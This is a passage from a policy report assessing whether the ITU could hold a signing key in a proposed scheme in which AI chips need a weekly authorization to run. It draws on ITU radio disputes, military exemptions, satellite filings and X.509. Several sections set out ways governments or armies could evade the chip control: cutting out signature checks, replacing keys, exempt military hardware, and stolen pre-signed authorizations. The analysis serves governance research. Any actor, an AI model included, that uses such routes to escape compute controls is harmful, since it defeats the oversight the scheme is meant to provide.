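The Board's conduct supports its claim to neutrality. It repeatedly asked Iran what it was doing to find the terminals and noted that the answers lacked detail. It refused to suspend SpaceX's filings. In March it deferred two late letters from Iran that were unrelated to its agenda, and Beaumier observed that much of their content seemed to fall outside the Board's mandate. The members who agreed to the decision against Norway included a Canadian, a Frenchman and an Italian, whose governments are allies of both Norway and the United States. That same spring the ITU Council, which is made up of governments, condemned Iran for its attacks in the Gulf. The Board's rules on independence seem to have made a difference.

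This is a good defence of a radio tribunal. Anyone who believes the Iranian government had no right to impose the blackout can still conclude that SpaceX should ignore the Board, and that governments should change the rule in 2027 to protect people during shutdowns. Changing the rule openly would be better than having the Board pretend it means something else.

The same defence would be less reassuring from a signer. The Board treated the effect of its decision on Iranians as outside its responsibility, but a signer deciding on a soft pause would mainly have to weigh the danger from an AI system against the harm to everybody who depends on the machines, including hospitals and people with no connection to AI development. A body used to applying a text might do the job well if governments had written down in advance exactly when it must refuse to sign, but it would be badly placed to make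 that judgement itself.

A repressive government could not use the weekly authorization the way Iran has tried to use the Radio Regulations, because the signers cannot single out one country or service. It could only press the signers to withhold authorization everywhere, which would be much harder to justify as an ordinary licensing matter.

### Whether a withheld signature would enforce itself

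The Board can only ask Norway to act. Norway then has to instruct SpaceX, and SpaceX has to disable the terminals. Nothing happens if either of them declines, and delay favours whoever wants the equipment to stay on. Holding a key might seem to solve this problem, because if chips needed a weekly authorization from the ITU, it could stop them without anybody's help.

Requiring a valid signature for chips to run would fix several weaknesses that the Starlink case exposed. A government could not keep its chips running by leaving letters unanswered. Nobody would have to find the machines, so there would be no dispute like the long one over whether SpaceX can locate its terminals. It also wouldn't matter whether the rules explicitly required a company to act, because the company would not have to do anything. As long as the trusted chip worked, a machine without a valid signature would sit idle,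 even if its owner disputed the ITU's mandate.

Chip authorizations would have been poorly suited to the original dispute, though. Suppose that in October 2023 every Starlink terminal had contained a trusted chip that needed a weekly signature from the ITU. One signature would have served all the terminals, so the Board could have stopped those in Iran only by stopping Starlink everywhere, including on ships and in Ukraine. It would almost certainly have kept signing. An all-or-nothing power is suitable for a worldwide emergency but nearly useless for making one country obey a particular rule.

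The key would also not help persuade states to install the mechanism. Norway and the United States have refused a request that concerns smuggled dishes in a single country, and installing the trusted chip would expose American AI data centres to a complete stop. Governments that resist the smaller demand are unlikely to accept the larger one merely because an international body asks. They might accept it if they feared an AI disaster more than they feared the signer, but then that fear, rather than enforcement, would be the main reason they complied.

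A determined government could undo the arrangement even after installing the chips. It could order data centres on its territory to cut out the component that checks signatures. If the hardware made this slow and expensive, the government could order new chips without the component from the manufacturer. Making advanced chips takes months, so if it placed the order at the start of a one-year pause, some of the chips could be running before the pause ended. Leaving the ITU would also free the government from any treaty duty to keep the mechanism in new chips.

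The public keys stored in the hardware could be an easier target. Engineers would want a way to replace them in case a signer lost its private key. But a government that controlled the replacement procedure could use it during a pause to replace the ITU's key with its own, and the chips would start again if the other two signers were still signing. Designers could require all three signers to approve a replacement, but then losing one key might make replacement impossible. They could instead give the power to a fourth body, which would need as much protection from governments as the signers do.

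Self-enforcement is therefore most valuable against a government that has accepted the scheme but does not want to carry out a particular decision. Such a government could not quietly fail to comply, as Norway did. It would have to act, at some expense. Removing components from thousands of machines takes time, and other countries might notice. This could be enough to sustain a pause of a few weeks, but probably not one of one to two years, unless the governments with the most chips still wanted the pause or at least feared the consequences of breaking it.

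Holding a signing key would also put the Board's members under more pressure. The Board has been willing to criticize the United States, which is encouraging, but SpaceX has kept its service in Iran and all of its frequencies despite the Board's decisions. The United States could therefore respond with a legal submission and later not respond at all. If the same twelve people could idle most of the world's AI chips by withholding a signature, they would face far more than legal arguments. Their willingness to issue an order that nobody had to obey is only weak evidence that they would refuse to sign under that pressure.

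## The military exemption and satellite jamming

The Starlink order concerned a company's civilian service, but Buterin worries most about armed forces and wants a chip scheme from which no government can exempt its own army. The ITU's Constitution, by contrast, leaves governments largely free to run military radio, and Russia has cited that freedom to explain jamming that disrupts satellite navigation for aircraft and ships around the Baltic Sea.

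### What Article 48 allows

The exemption is in Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, which has three provisions.

- Member States keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations (No. 202).
- These installations must still, "so far as possible", follow the rules on helping in distress, on preventing harmful interference, and on the frequencies and types of emission that suit the service they perform (No. 203).
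- When they carry messages for the public or take part in other services that the ITU's regulations govern, they must "in general" comply with the rules for those services (No. 204).

Harmful interference means transmissions that endanger a safety service or seriously disrupt another radio service. Under Article 48, an army can set up a jammer without asking the ITU, but it must avoid harmful interference to others "so far as possible". The article doesn't say who decides what is possible. Other provisions can be cited for either a looser or a stricter reading. No. 37 excuses military services exempted under Article 48 from the general duty to obey the treaty, while No. 197 requires "all stations, whatever their purpose" to avoid harmful interference.

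Governments have insisted on a clause like this since they signed the first international radio convention in Berlin in 1906, because an army that disclosed its frequencies, power levels and antenna positions would help its enemies find and jam its radios. Few governments would have joined a radio treaty that required such disclosure.

### Using the exemption to avoid questions

The exemption can also be useful to a government that has nothing military to hide. To keep a satellite network in the Master Register, a government must use the frequencies by certain deadlines, and the Radiocommunication Bureau can investigate whether it does.

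In July 2022 the Radio Regulations Board described the complaints it had received about the use of Article 48, in an annex to the ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 90th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022). Some governments had allegedly invoked the article only after the Bureau began an investigation, which ended the questions and let them keep their rights in the register. Others had allegedly invoked it for frequencies that no military installation used. The Board had also heard of governments that objected to a neighbour's plans for ground-based radio, then cited Article 48 to avoid describing the stations they wanted to protect. Without those details, the neighbour could not work out how to avoid interfering with the stations.

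The Board thought that invoking Article 48 solely to block an investigation was incompatible with the Constitution. But in 2015 a world radiocommunication conference had concluded that once a government explicitly invoked the article, neither the Bureau nor the Board could ask it for information. Without that information, the Board could not distinguish a secret military satellite from one that did not exist, so it could not decide the cases. The 2019 conference referred the problem to the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, and the Board asked that conference to confirm four points.

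The conference responded by adopting Resolution 216 in Bucharest on 11 October 2022, as reported in Agerpres' *ITU 2022 resolution on military radio frequencies for national defence services* (2022). The text is in the ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023).

| What the Board wanted confirmed | What Resolution 216 provides |
|---|---|
| A state that invokes Article 48 must use the frequencies exclusively for military radio. | The state undertakes to use them for military radio and to withdraw the claim if that use ends. |
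| No state may invoke it for civilian or mixed use. | The ordinary rules apply if a non-military installation uses the frequencies. The conference only invites states to consider keeping military and civilian frequencies separate. |
| The Bureau and the Board may ask questions, and may apply the ordinary rules if reliable information contradicts the claim. | They may, but the state can withhold anything that might harm its defence installations, and it can appeal. |
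| Military stations have international recognition and protection only for frequencies in the Master Register. | The resolution recognizes that these rights come from the register. |

This was an improvement, because the Bureau can now at least ask governments about their claims. The resolution also gave governments until 20 November 2023 to withdraw old claims without necessarily having to explain them, which was a sensible way to remove false ones quietly. It required the Secretary-General to report to the next Plenipotentiary Conference, which met in Doha in November 2026, on how the resolution was working.

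The appeal is the weak part, because a government that disagrees with the Board can appeal to the next world radiocommunication conference, and the Board's decision has no effect in the meantime. The last conference closed on 15 December 2023. The next opens in Shanghai on 18 October 2027, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS (2026). A government that lost its case early in 2024 could therefore have delayed the result for more than three and a half years.

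Franzoso (2023), in *ITU Resolution 216 (2022) Art. 9 and the "Third Way"*, argues that a state whose appeal fails should be held responsible for its conduct while the appeal was pending, because the Board's decisions are part of the ITU's consistent and binding practice. This is hard to reconcile with a resolution that expressly suspends the decision during that time. Franzoso also acknowledges that neither the ITU's treaties nor general international law makes the conference's ruling retroactive. Even if he is right, holding the state responsible years later would do little to help a neighbour that needed the frequencies at the time.

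Article 48 can help a state avoid ITU scrutiny, but it gives little help to a state that needs something from the ITU, as a recent case shows. In 2024 Germany asked the Bureau to examine whether Italy had brought two networks of its military satellite programme, SICRAL, back into use. Italy responded by repeating its Article 48 claim, according to the ITU's minutes of March 2026. But that month Italy also wanted more time to replace its satellites. The Board found that Italy had not documented its case well enough and asked for more evidence at its next meeting.

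### The jamming of European satellites

Someone on the ground can jam a communications satellite by sending it a strong signal on the frequency a broadcaster uses. The satellite may then relay the wrong signal, or an unusable one, to everyone who receives that channel.

By early July 2024, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had reported multiple cases of interference, and the satellite companies Eutelsat and SES blamed Russia, according to Space Intel Report's *ITU Radio Regulations Board*. The Board asked Russia for information that summer. The ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 98th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) records that Russia had still not supplied it by March 2025, when the Board considered new complaints from Sweden, France and Luxembourg of interference with satellites at 5° east. Russian officials had met the Swedes and the French a few days earlier.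 Russia said it had found no interference when it investigated.

Two separate reports from a monitoring station at Leeheim, in Germany, confirmed that the signals came from Russian territory and the Crimean Peninsula. The Board considered the locations beyond dispute and saw no need for more measurements. It asked Russia to stop any deliberate interference immediately and to report on its investigation. It also wanted Russia to check whether ground stations at or near those locations could transmit on the affected frequencies. But it decided it was still too early to publicize the case.

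The Board's agendas for March and June 2026 had no separate item on the satellites at 5° east. The interference may have eased, or the governments may have seen little point in complaining again.

### The jamming of satellite navigation

Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, which makes them easier to disrupt. A jammer drowns them out, while a spoofer imitates them so that a receiver calculates a false position.

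Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania complained to the Board in March 2025, and Finland joined them that summer. Finland and Lithuania also reported interference with mobile phone networks. In July the Board found that Russia was deliberately interfering with navigation receivers in the region to protect its own infrastructure, according to the ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*. The Board said a military conflict between two nations could not justify endangering the lives and critical infrastructure of others. It told Russia to stop immediately and repeated this in November.

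By March 2026 the interference had worsened. The three Baltic states reported that it was happening daily and now affected receivers at ground level as well as at high altitude. In some areas, spoofing made up half of the interference.

Russia gave its fullest answer in an online meeting with Lithuania on 12 March 2026, which the ITU's minutes describe. It said it was protecting nuclear power stations and other sites from threats that relied on satellite navigation, and was not trying to disrupt services in neighbouring countries. It also said that military installations covered by Article 48 might be causing the interference. Lithuania replied that No. 203 still obliged Russia to prevent the interference. The Russian officials said that another authority set the power and duration of the signals, and that discussions between ministries would take three to six months.

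Later that month the Board strongly urged Russia to solve the problem immediately. It cited Article 45, on harmful interference, and Article 47, on false signals, but its decision did not mention Russia's Article 48 claim. At the meeting that ended on 3 July, Lithuania said that jamming and spoofing continued and that Russia had not responded to its reports, according to the ITU's *无线电规则委员会第102次会议决定摘要* (2026) ("Summary of Decisions of the 102nd Meeting"). The Board again urged Russia to stop and asked its staff for a progress report at the meeting of 26 to 30 October. Russia's six months ended in September.

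Russia's argument has merit, because drones that navigate by satellite can threaten a nuclear power station, and a government that jams them may not be able to stop the signal at the border. The Board's finding that the interference was deliberate is also compatible with Russia's statement that its neighbours were not the target. But No. 203 requires Russia to limit the harm as far as possible, and its neighbours reported that the harm was growing. The argument also does not apply to the television satellites, where Russia claimed to have found nothing.

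Israel's conduct suggests that Russia could do more. Jordan and Egypt had complained that Israeli signals were disrupting satellite navigation. After meetings in July 2025, Israel promised to transmit only against imminent, verifiable threats to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November the ITU had received no further complaints. The threats to Russia may last longer than those to Israel, but Russia has not publicly offered its neighbours any comparable limit.

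Article 48 is only partly to blame, because the ITU depends on governments to carry out its decisions about civilian transmitters as well as military ones. Civilian radio stations in Italy have interfered with those of neighbouring countries for years, and the Board was still complaining about the lack of progress in July 2026, although nobody in that dispute claims a military exemption. The exemption mostly gives an unwilling government a more respectable reason to refuse.

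Russia also invokes the rules when they benefit it. At the same July meeting, it complained that someone in Ukraine had been deliberately jamming its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, affecting television, radio and commercial networks. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with Article 45, as it had urged Russia. The Board deserves credit for its neutrality, but its appeals have not stopped the jamming in the Baltic.

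### Whether the ITU counts as non-military

On an ordinary reading, the ITU meets Buterin's requirement that at least one signer have no military affiliation. It commands no forces, and its stated purposes include "facilitating peaceful relations". Most of its member states have armies, as do most members of any worldwide organization of governments.

The ITU has remained civilian partly by not regulating militaries. Buterin presumably wants a non-military signer because it would be more willing to stop military machines, but the ITU has little experience of doing so.

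The ITU's members would probably ask for a military exemption from the weekly authorization. They are used to having one for radio, and the Italian case shows that Russia is not the only country that relies on it. Governments have also written military exemptions into AI law. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence.

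Members might also want an exemption from disclosure. Resolution 216 lets a state withhold information that could harm its defence installations. If the ITU applied the same rule to AI, a government whose army had built a dangerous system could refuse to discuss it. The ITU might then keep signing authorizations because it had no evidence of danger.

### How an army could escape the weekly authorization

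A government can often end an inquiry by invoking Article 48, but invoking it would not restart an idle data centre. The weekly authorization covers all devices at once, so the trusted chip checks the signatures in the same way whether its owner is a bank or an army. A military data centre would therefore need the ITU's signature every week, much as Italy needed the ITU's agreement when it asked for more time.

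The signers also couldn't safely issue a special authorization for armies during a pause, because any company that obtained a copy could use it to restart its own machines. The signers could secretly pass the signatures to defence ministries, but all three would have to cooperate, and the optional blockchain check would defeat the plan.

A government that wanted an exemption would therefore do best to get it before the chips left the factory. It could try to write one into the specifications in several ways.

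- The treaty could define industrial AI hardware to exclude equipment for national defence, so manufacturers would leave the trusted chip out of it.
- Military hardware could contain a trusted chip that checks a key held by the defence ministry. An inspector who only looked for the component would see nothing wrong.
- Military chips could accept an authorization for two years instead of one week, long enough to outlast the whole pause.
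- The army could buy ordinary chips but bar inspectors from its bases, then remove the part that checks signatures.

The first three would need the manufacturer's help, which gives inspectors a chance to catch them. Relatively few factories make advanced chips, and inspectors could take samples there and test which keys the chips accept and for how long, without entering a military base. Sampling would work much less well in a country that makes its own chips and keeps the factories closed, and it would not help if the treaty openly allowed the exemption.

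Even a small open exemption could be too large for a soft pause, which has to cut at least 90 percent of the world's compute. Exempt hardware could not exceed 10 percent even if everything else stopped. Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in their 2025 data, so armies probably own only a modest share, but they also rent computing from commercial cloud companies. If mixed use qualified for the exemption, a company could take on some military work and order exempt chips for a whole data centre. The Board wanted to rule out this kind of arrangement for radio in 2022, but the conference did not clearly do so.

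Even a small military exemption could leave armies with all the AI compute still running during a pause. If armies had 5 percent of the world's compute and everyone else stopped, the pause would still meet Buterin's target. Someone who mainly feared reckless companies might accept the exemption to get the American and Chinese governments to agree, but for Buterin it would defeat much of the purpose.

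## Satellite registration and the X.509 certificate standard as technical experience

The signer would have to produce a correct signature every week and keep its key safe. Two parts of the ITU's technical work seem to have prepared it for this. It keeps the register of satellite frequencies, in which a government loses its rights if its satellites are not in orbit by a deadline. It also publishes X.509, the standard for the certificates that secure web connections. These certificates depend on the same kind of digital signature as Buterin's scheme.

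### One satellite filing from start to finish

A company that wants to run a network of broadband satellites cannot apply to the ITU directly, so it asks a government to file for it. The filing then goes through these stages, some of which can overlap.

1. **Submission.** The government sends the Radiocommunication Bureau a coordination request, which describes the orbits, frequencies, power levels and antennas. The date on which the Bureau receives it largely fixes the network's place in the queue.
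2. **Examination and publication.** The Bureau's engineers check the request against the Radio Regulations, mostly with software, and identify the countries whose networks it might affect. They publish the results in a circular that comes out every two weeks.
3. **Coordination.** Other governments normally have four months to object. The filing government then negotiates with them over matters such as power and antenna direction, which can take years.
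4. **Recording.** The government sends a notice with the final technical details. If these pass a second examination, the Bureau enters the frequencies in the Master Register.
5. **Bringing into use.** Within seven years of the original request, the operator must have a satellite in place that can use the frequencies, and must keep it there for 90 days.
6. **Milestones.** In many frequency bands, the operator of a large constellation must have 10 percent of its satellites in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, 50 percent after five years and all of them after seven. If it falls short, the Bureau reduces the number of satellites in the register.

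If the government misses the seven-year deadline, the Bureau cancels the filing, but it gives plenty of warning. In June 2024, for example, it sent out the ITU's *Application of Nos. 11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2024), a reminder about networks whose seven years would end between January and June 2025. The Bureau can also question a network already in the register, and the Radio Regulations Board can remove it, as it did with the Chinese network BLMIT-1.

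The satellite system resembles the weekly authorization in that a right expires unless someone acts. But in the satellite system the operator and its government have to act, and if the Bureau is slow, they mostly just wait. Under the weekly authorization, the ITU itself would have to act, so its delays would stop the chips.

An entry in the Master Register is also weaker than a signature. It obliges governments with later networks to avoid interfering with the recorded one, but a satellite can transmit without an entry and can continue transmitting after its entry is cancelled.

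### Backlog, staff and fees

The Bureau is supposed to publish a coordination request within four months, but in March 2026 it was taking 14, according to the ITU's minutes of that month's Board meeting. The delay had been shrinking since May 2025, and the Bureau was publishing its other satellite notices on time. It also has new work under a 2023 resolution on how far satellites may depart from their registered orbits. By 3 February it had received 46 submissions under the resolution and published 17 notices about them.

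The department that handles space filings is small, probably a few dozen people. Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, told the Board in March that a recruitment freeze had worried him but the situation had since improved. The Council later decided to give the department more resources for two years to clear the backlog. Governments pay processing fees that can reach tens of thousands of francs for a complicated network, though each member gets one free filing a year.

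The weekly chip authorization is one short message, while each satellite coordination request is different and may run to thousands of technical details. A ten-month delay in handling those requests therefore doesn't mean that the ITU would sign chip authorizations ten months late. The freeze is more worrying, because it shows that ordinary budget problems can leave the ITU short of staff in one of its most important services. A signing office would need trained people every week, whereas a satellite operator can survive a wait for publication.

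The Bureau has handled at least one emergency well. When the war with Iran began, Iran stopped sending comments on other countries' filings and might have lost the chance to object. The Board told the Bureau to treat Iran as objecting to every filing that might affect it. By July Iran's comments were arriving again, so the Board asked the Bureau to consult Iran and drop the measure if nobody needed it any more, according to the ITU's summary of the Board's meeting. A signer would need similar rules for when a government or AI company stops responding, preferably written before an emergency.

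### Who gets more time

Satellites are often late, and the Board can extend a deadline in two situations. One is a delay caused by another satellite on the same rocket. The other is force majeure, an event that the operator could not foresee, avoid or control and that made it impossible to meet the deadline.

According to SatNews (2026), on 10 July 2026 the Board denied more time to Globalstar, a satellite phone company that Amazon was buying for $11.6 billion. The request concerned a network that France had filed under the names HIBLEO-X and HIBLEO-4. Globalstar reportedly blamed an earthquake that damaged a Thales Alenia Space factory in L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009, and the Board reportedly answered that the company should have assessed the risks of its contractor's site. Forrester (2026), in *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time*, gives the same account but attributes part of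 the decision to the American regulator, which has no role in the Board's rulings.

There are good reasons to doubt this account. The Board's meeting closed on 3 July, a week before the supposed decision. Neither the July decisions nor the March agenda includes a request for either network. An earthquake 17 years ago would also be an unlikely reason to give for satellites still under construction. The reporters may have garbled a real dispute, but the case is poor evidence of how the Board behaves.

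The ITU did record a refusal from the same July meeting. Australia had asked for two more years for Optus-11, a communications satellite that its builder had promised for May 2023 and now expects to deliver in August 2027. The deadlines were in May 2027 and January 2028, depending on the frequency band. The satellite probably could not launch before mid-2028, and would then need about six months to reach its position. Forrester (2026), in *ITU denies Australia’s request for satellite launch delay*, reports that the problem had also affected at least nine other satellites, and that Optus considered a simpler design but found it unworkable. The Board replied that the delay was not force majeure, because the operator had accepted a high risk by knowingly choosing a complex satellite on an unproven platform.

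Four other governments asked for more time at that meeting, and the Board told all of them to come back in October with better evidence. One was Liechtenstein, which had awarded its frequency filings to Open Cosmos, a European satellite company, according to GPSJ's *LIECHTENSTEIN’S SPECTRUM AWARD TO OPEN COSMOS PROPELS EUROPE*. Liechtenstein's regulator had been confident the company could meet its 2026 and 2028 deadlines, according to Space Intel Report's *Liechtenstein Office for Communications*.

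Liechtenstein's satellite operator missed the 50 percent milestone, which fell on 10 June 2026. The ITU's summary does not name the operator, but the details fit Open Cosmos. The operator had been negotiating to launch 24 satellites in May, but on 12 January the type of rocket it planned to use failed in flight. It signed with another launch company two days after the deadline, and Liechtenstein asked for an extension until 30 June 2027. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board thought this might be force majeure, but it wanted proof that the satellites would have been ready in May. It also wanted an explanation of why the plan differed from the one it had seen in 2023, when it excused Liechtenstein from the 10 percent milestone. It suspended the deadline in the meantime.

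SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026) reported on 6 October that the request was still open. At the end of that month, the ITU granted the extension but halved the permitted size of the constellation, according to Space Intel Report. Vaterland's *Liechtensteins Satelliten erhalten Aufschub* ("Liechtenstein's Satellites Get a Reprieve") called the result joy and sorrow at once.

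A signer could not copy this compromise, sensible as it looks, because the weekly authorization covers every device at once. The Board also did not decide until about twenty weeks after the deadline. It could wait that long because suspending the deadline did little harm to anyone. A signer that did the same would keep signing while it waited for better evidence, which might be the wrong choice if the danger was real.

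The Board does usually make applicants prove their case, which is useful. In July it repeatedly noted that governments had supplied no details to support their claims. If the ITU treated AI companies this way, they would have to show that their systems were safe before it signed. But all the companies depend on the same signature, so one company's incomplete paperwork could stop every company's chips.

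The Board is also careful not to exceed its powers. Several developing countries have asked for extensions because of their circumstances, without claiming force majeure. Governments have never adopted criteria for such requests, so the Board decided in July to explain on its website that it cannot grant them. This restraint would benefit a signer with precise instructions, but it might lead the signer to keep signing authorizations if a new kind of danger arose that the instructions did not cover.

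### Filings for satellites that nobody may build

A long-standing weakness of the satellite registration system is that it rewards governments for filing early and for more than anyone needs. An early filing gets priority over later ones, the fee is tiny compared with the cost of a satellite, and the government has seven years before it must show any result. People in the industry call the resulting filings "paper satellites".

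Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites of its own, claimed 16 positions in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite appears to stay still. After protests it kept six, which it could lease to foreign companies. More recent filings are far bigger. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. Andrew Falle and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2023 that governments had filed for over a million satellites between 2017 and 2022. SatNews, in a 2026 headline, accused China of "spectrum squatting" to reserve 244,000 satellite slots.

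Filings meant only to reserve orbits and frequencies are hard to distinguish from sincere but ambitious plans. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres in orbit, a plan many people would have called a fantasy if a smaller company had proposed it. The Bureau can ask for the names of the manufacturer and launch provider, but it has no inspectors to visit the factory.

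Governments adopted the milestones in 2019 to deal with this problem. The Open Cosmos decision suggests that they work to some extent, but they take effect late. The 50 percent milestone comes twelve years after the original request, so Liechtenstein's filing had held its place in the queue since about 2014.

Nobody could file speculatively for a weekly authorization, because the signers take no applications. But the ITU has run its satellite register for decades on what governments declare, and it has had trouble checking whether those declarations are true. It would have the same trouble confirming that every large data centre contained trusted chips, and the machines there are easier to hide than satellites.

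### What X.509 does

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic between a visitor and a bank's website, but it takes a certificate to prove that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. X.509 specifies its contents: the name, the public key, a serial number, the issuer, the dates on which the certificate becomes valid and expires, and the issuer's signature.

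The issuer is a certificate authority, an organization that checks whether an applicant controls the website and then signs the certificate. The browser checks this signature with the authority's public key. That key may come with a certificate from another authority, and so on up a chain, until the browser reaches a public key that the browser's maker has built in. The matching private key is a root key. Anyone who stole one could produce convincing certificates for any website, so authorities keep their root keys offline in guarded rooms.

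The three public keys inside Buterin's trusted chip would serve the same purpose as the keys built into a browser. Engineers could use an X.509 certificate as the weekly authorization by setting it to expire a week after it takes effect. The chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back, or the owner could keep using an old certificate. The 2019 edition of X.509 also lets a certificate carry a second signature of a different type, to help users move to methods that should resist quantum computers. That could be useful for hardware that has to check signatures for many years.

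The ITU's standards committee first published X.509 in 1988, as part of a plan for a worldwide electronic directory that never developed as its designers hoped. The ITU now maintains the standard with two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC, but much of the work that makes web certificates secure happens outside the ITU. The IETF, the engineers' group that opposed New IP, wrote the detailed rules for using X.509 on the Internet. Browser makers choose which certificate authorities to trust, and negotiate the rules for issuing certificates with the authorities in a joint forum. Since March 2026 these rules, in which the ITU had no say, have limited new public web certificates to 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

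### Whether the ITU holds any keys

The ITU could write the X.509 standard without ever having guarded a signing key. It does not appear to run a certificate authority or any public signing service, and the main browsers do not trust any ITU root key. It must hold some ordinary private keys, as anyone with a secure website does, but losing one would be only an inconvenience. Around 2000, the ITU worked with WISeKey, a Geneva company, to promote electronic commerce in developing countries, and WISeKey supplied the certificate technology.

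Another UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), has experience closer to signing AI chip authorizations. It runs a directory that border officers use to check the chips in passports, and it signs a master list of the national X.509 certificates used in that check. So governments are willing to let a UN body hold a signing key, at least when little depends on it. If ICAO failed to sign its list one month, countries could use the previous list or exchange certificates directly, and travellers would probably not notice.

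ICANN has the most relevant experience. It looks after the root key of the domain name system, which lets computers check that the answer to a domain name query is genuine. It keeps the key in special hardware at two guarded sites in the United States. About four times a year, ICANN's staff and volunteers from several countries meet at one of the sites, open the safes and sign the material for the next few months. Anyone can watch online. In February 2020 a faulty lock kept a safe shut and delayed the ceremony by a few days, but the domain name system kept working because the existing signatures had not yet expired.

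A weekly signer could get the same slack by preparing signatures months ahead. But a thief or a government could then take the stored signatures and use them during a pause, so that signer could no longer stop the chips by refusing to sign. The ITU would have to choose between the risk that a problem such as a jammed safe delays signing and the risk that stored signatures are stolen, a choice it has never had to make. It would also be learning from ICANN, whose control of domain names some ITU members have spent years trying to reduce.

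### Security incidents

The best-documented attack on the ITU came during the Dubai conference of December 2012. Part of its website went offline for about two hours, and some delegates could not reach their working documents. The ITU blamed hackers. There is no well-known case of anyone secretly altering the Master Register.

That is only mildly reassuring. UN bodies have legal immunities and often keep quiet about break-ins. Hackers entered servers at the UN's Geneva office in 2019, and staff learned the extent of it only when *The New Humanitarian* published the story in January 2020. ICAO was seriously hacked in 2016, and Canada's CBC later reported that employees had tried to hide how badly they had handled it. The ITU has also had less to steal, since it publishes most of the satellite data it collects, and a key that could halt most of the world's AI chips would attract much better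 attackers.

Even a company whose whole business is guarding keys can fail badly at it. In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to spy on the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell the public until late August. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

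### Compared with signing every week

| | Satellite filings | Publishing X.509 | Weekly authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A steady flow of different cases, a circular every two weeks, about three Board meetings a year | Nine editions from 1988 to 2019 | One message a week |
| Urgency | Deadlines are years away, and the Board can excuse a missed one afterwards | Very little | The chips stop if the message is late |
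| Secrecy | No signing key | No signing key | A private key that governments might try to steal |
| Effect of an error | One network gains or loses its rights, and the government can appeal | Faulty products, which engineers can usually repair | All the chips stop, or a dangerous system keeps running |
| Judgement | Mostly calculation, with some judgement about excuses | Agreement among engineers | None in a normal week, and a great deal in a crisis |

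Frequency is the easiest difference to overcome. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, automatically issues millions of certificates a day, some of which last only six days. If the ITU can publish a circular every two weeks, it can surely send one message a week. Deciding what to send is harder, because the Board has provisionally set its 2027 meetings for February, late May and September, 13 to 16 weeks apart. It would need a different way of working to review the evidence before each signature.

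The ITU is much less familiar with the consequences of missing a deadline, though the industry it serves knows them well. In December 2018 a certificate expired in Ericsson's network software, and more than 30 million customers of the British operator O2 lost mobile data for most of a day. The cause was a failure to renew the certificate in time, not an attack, and a signer of chip authorizations could make the same mistake in any of the 52 weeks of the year.

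Some of the ITU's experience would still be valuable. It knows how to run one register for governments that distrust each other, and to apply the same deadlines to China, Australia and Liechtenstein. Its staff follow written procedures, give advance warning and publish their reasons. They could also write a clear public format for the authorization, with X.509 as the obvious starting point. Few other organizations have a record of keeping a schedule with nearly every state as a member.

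The ITU lacks the skill to guard a key but could acquire it by hiring people who have run a certificate authority, copying ICANN's key ceremonies and practising for a year or two with a key that controls nothing. Learning enough about chips to recognize when someone has altered a trusted component would take longer, because the Bureau's engineers know antennas and interference rather than processors. Judging whether an AI system is dangerous is even further from their work. In the Optus case, the Board had a contract, a delivery schedule and a settled definition of force majeure, whereas a signer in an AI crisis might have a few disputed test results, no agreed definition of danger and less than a week to decide.

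## AI for Good and the ITU's work on AI and computing

Besides its radio engineers, the ITU has staff who work on AI. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), a 2025 review found more than 100 AI activities across the organization and over 40 employees who help run them. Most of this work is events, training and voluntary standards.

### What AI for Good does

AI for Good is the best-known part of the ITU's AI work. It began in 2017 as a summit in Geneva on using AI against problems such as hunger, disease and climate change. It is now a year-round programme that the ITU leads with more than 50 UN partners. It holds webinars almost daily, runs competitions for start-ups and robotics teams, and has an online network of over 55,000 members.

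- A map shows where people have no mobile coverage and so could not receive a disaster alert on their phones. It has results for 33 countries.
- Smallholder farmers in Lesotho can get advice from an open-source AI service that the ITU supports with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.
- An annual catalogue of AI projects across the UN system listed 729 of them in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier.
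- Workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia trained 253 people from 16 countries.
- A Nigerian engineer, Israel Adegoke, won an ITU competition with a language model for health questionnaires, as Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*, told the summit.

Sponsors help pay for the summit. In 2026 the top tier was Microsoft, the consulting firm Deloitte, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and China's three big state-owned telephone companies, according to a media advisory from the ITU (2026). The Japanese and South Korean governments, Amazon's cloud company and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE were in the second tier. The ITU also began charging some participants that year, though member governments and civil society organizations still attend free.

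The ITU is fairly open about this money. Its *Extrabudgetary contributions received in 2025* (2026) lists the amount and purpose of each contribution, such as CHF 20,000 from Innovate Australia to sponsor that year's summit. But the programme is growing faster than its budget, which gives it good reason to keep its sponsors happy. In March 2026 the staff asked the Council for more money.

### Geneva in July 2026

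The 2026 summit ran from 7 to 10 July, directly after the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting created by the UN General Assembly. The ITU coordinated the Dialogue's secretariat with UNESCO, and Bogdan-Martin said that leaders from more than 160 countries took part. The whole week, which included a separate forum on digital development, drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

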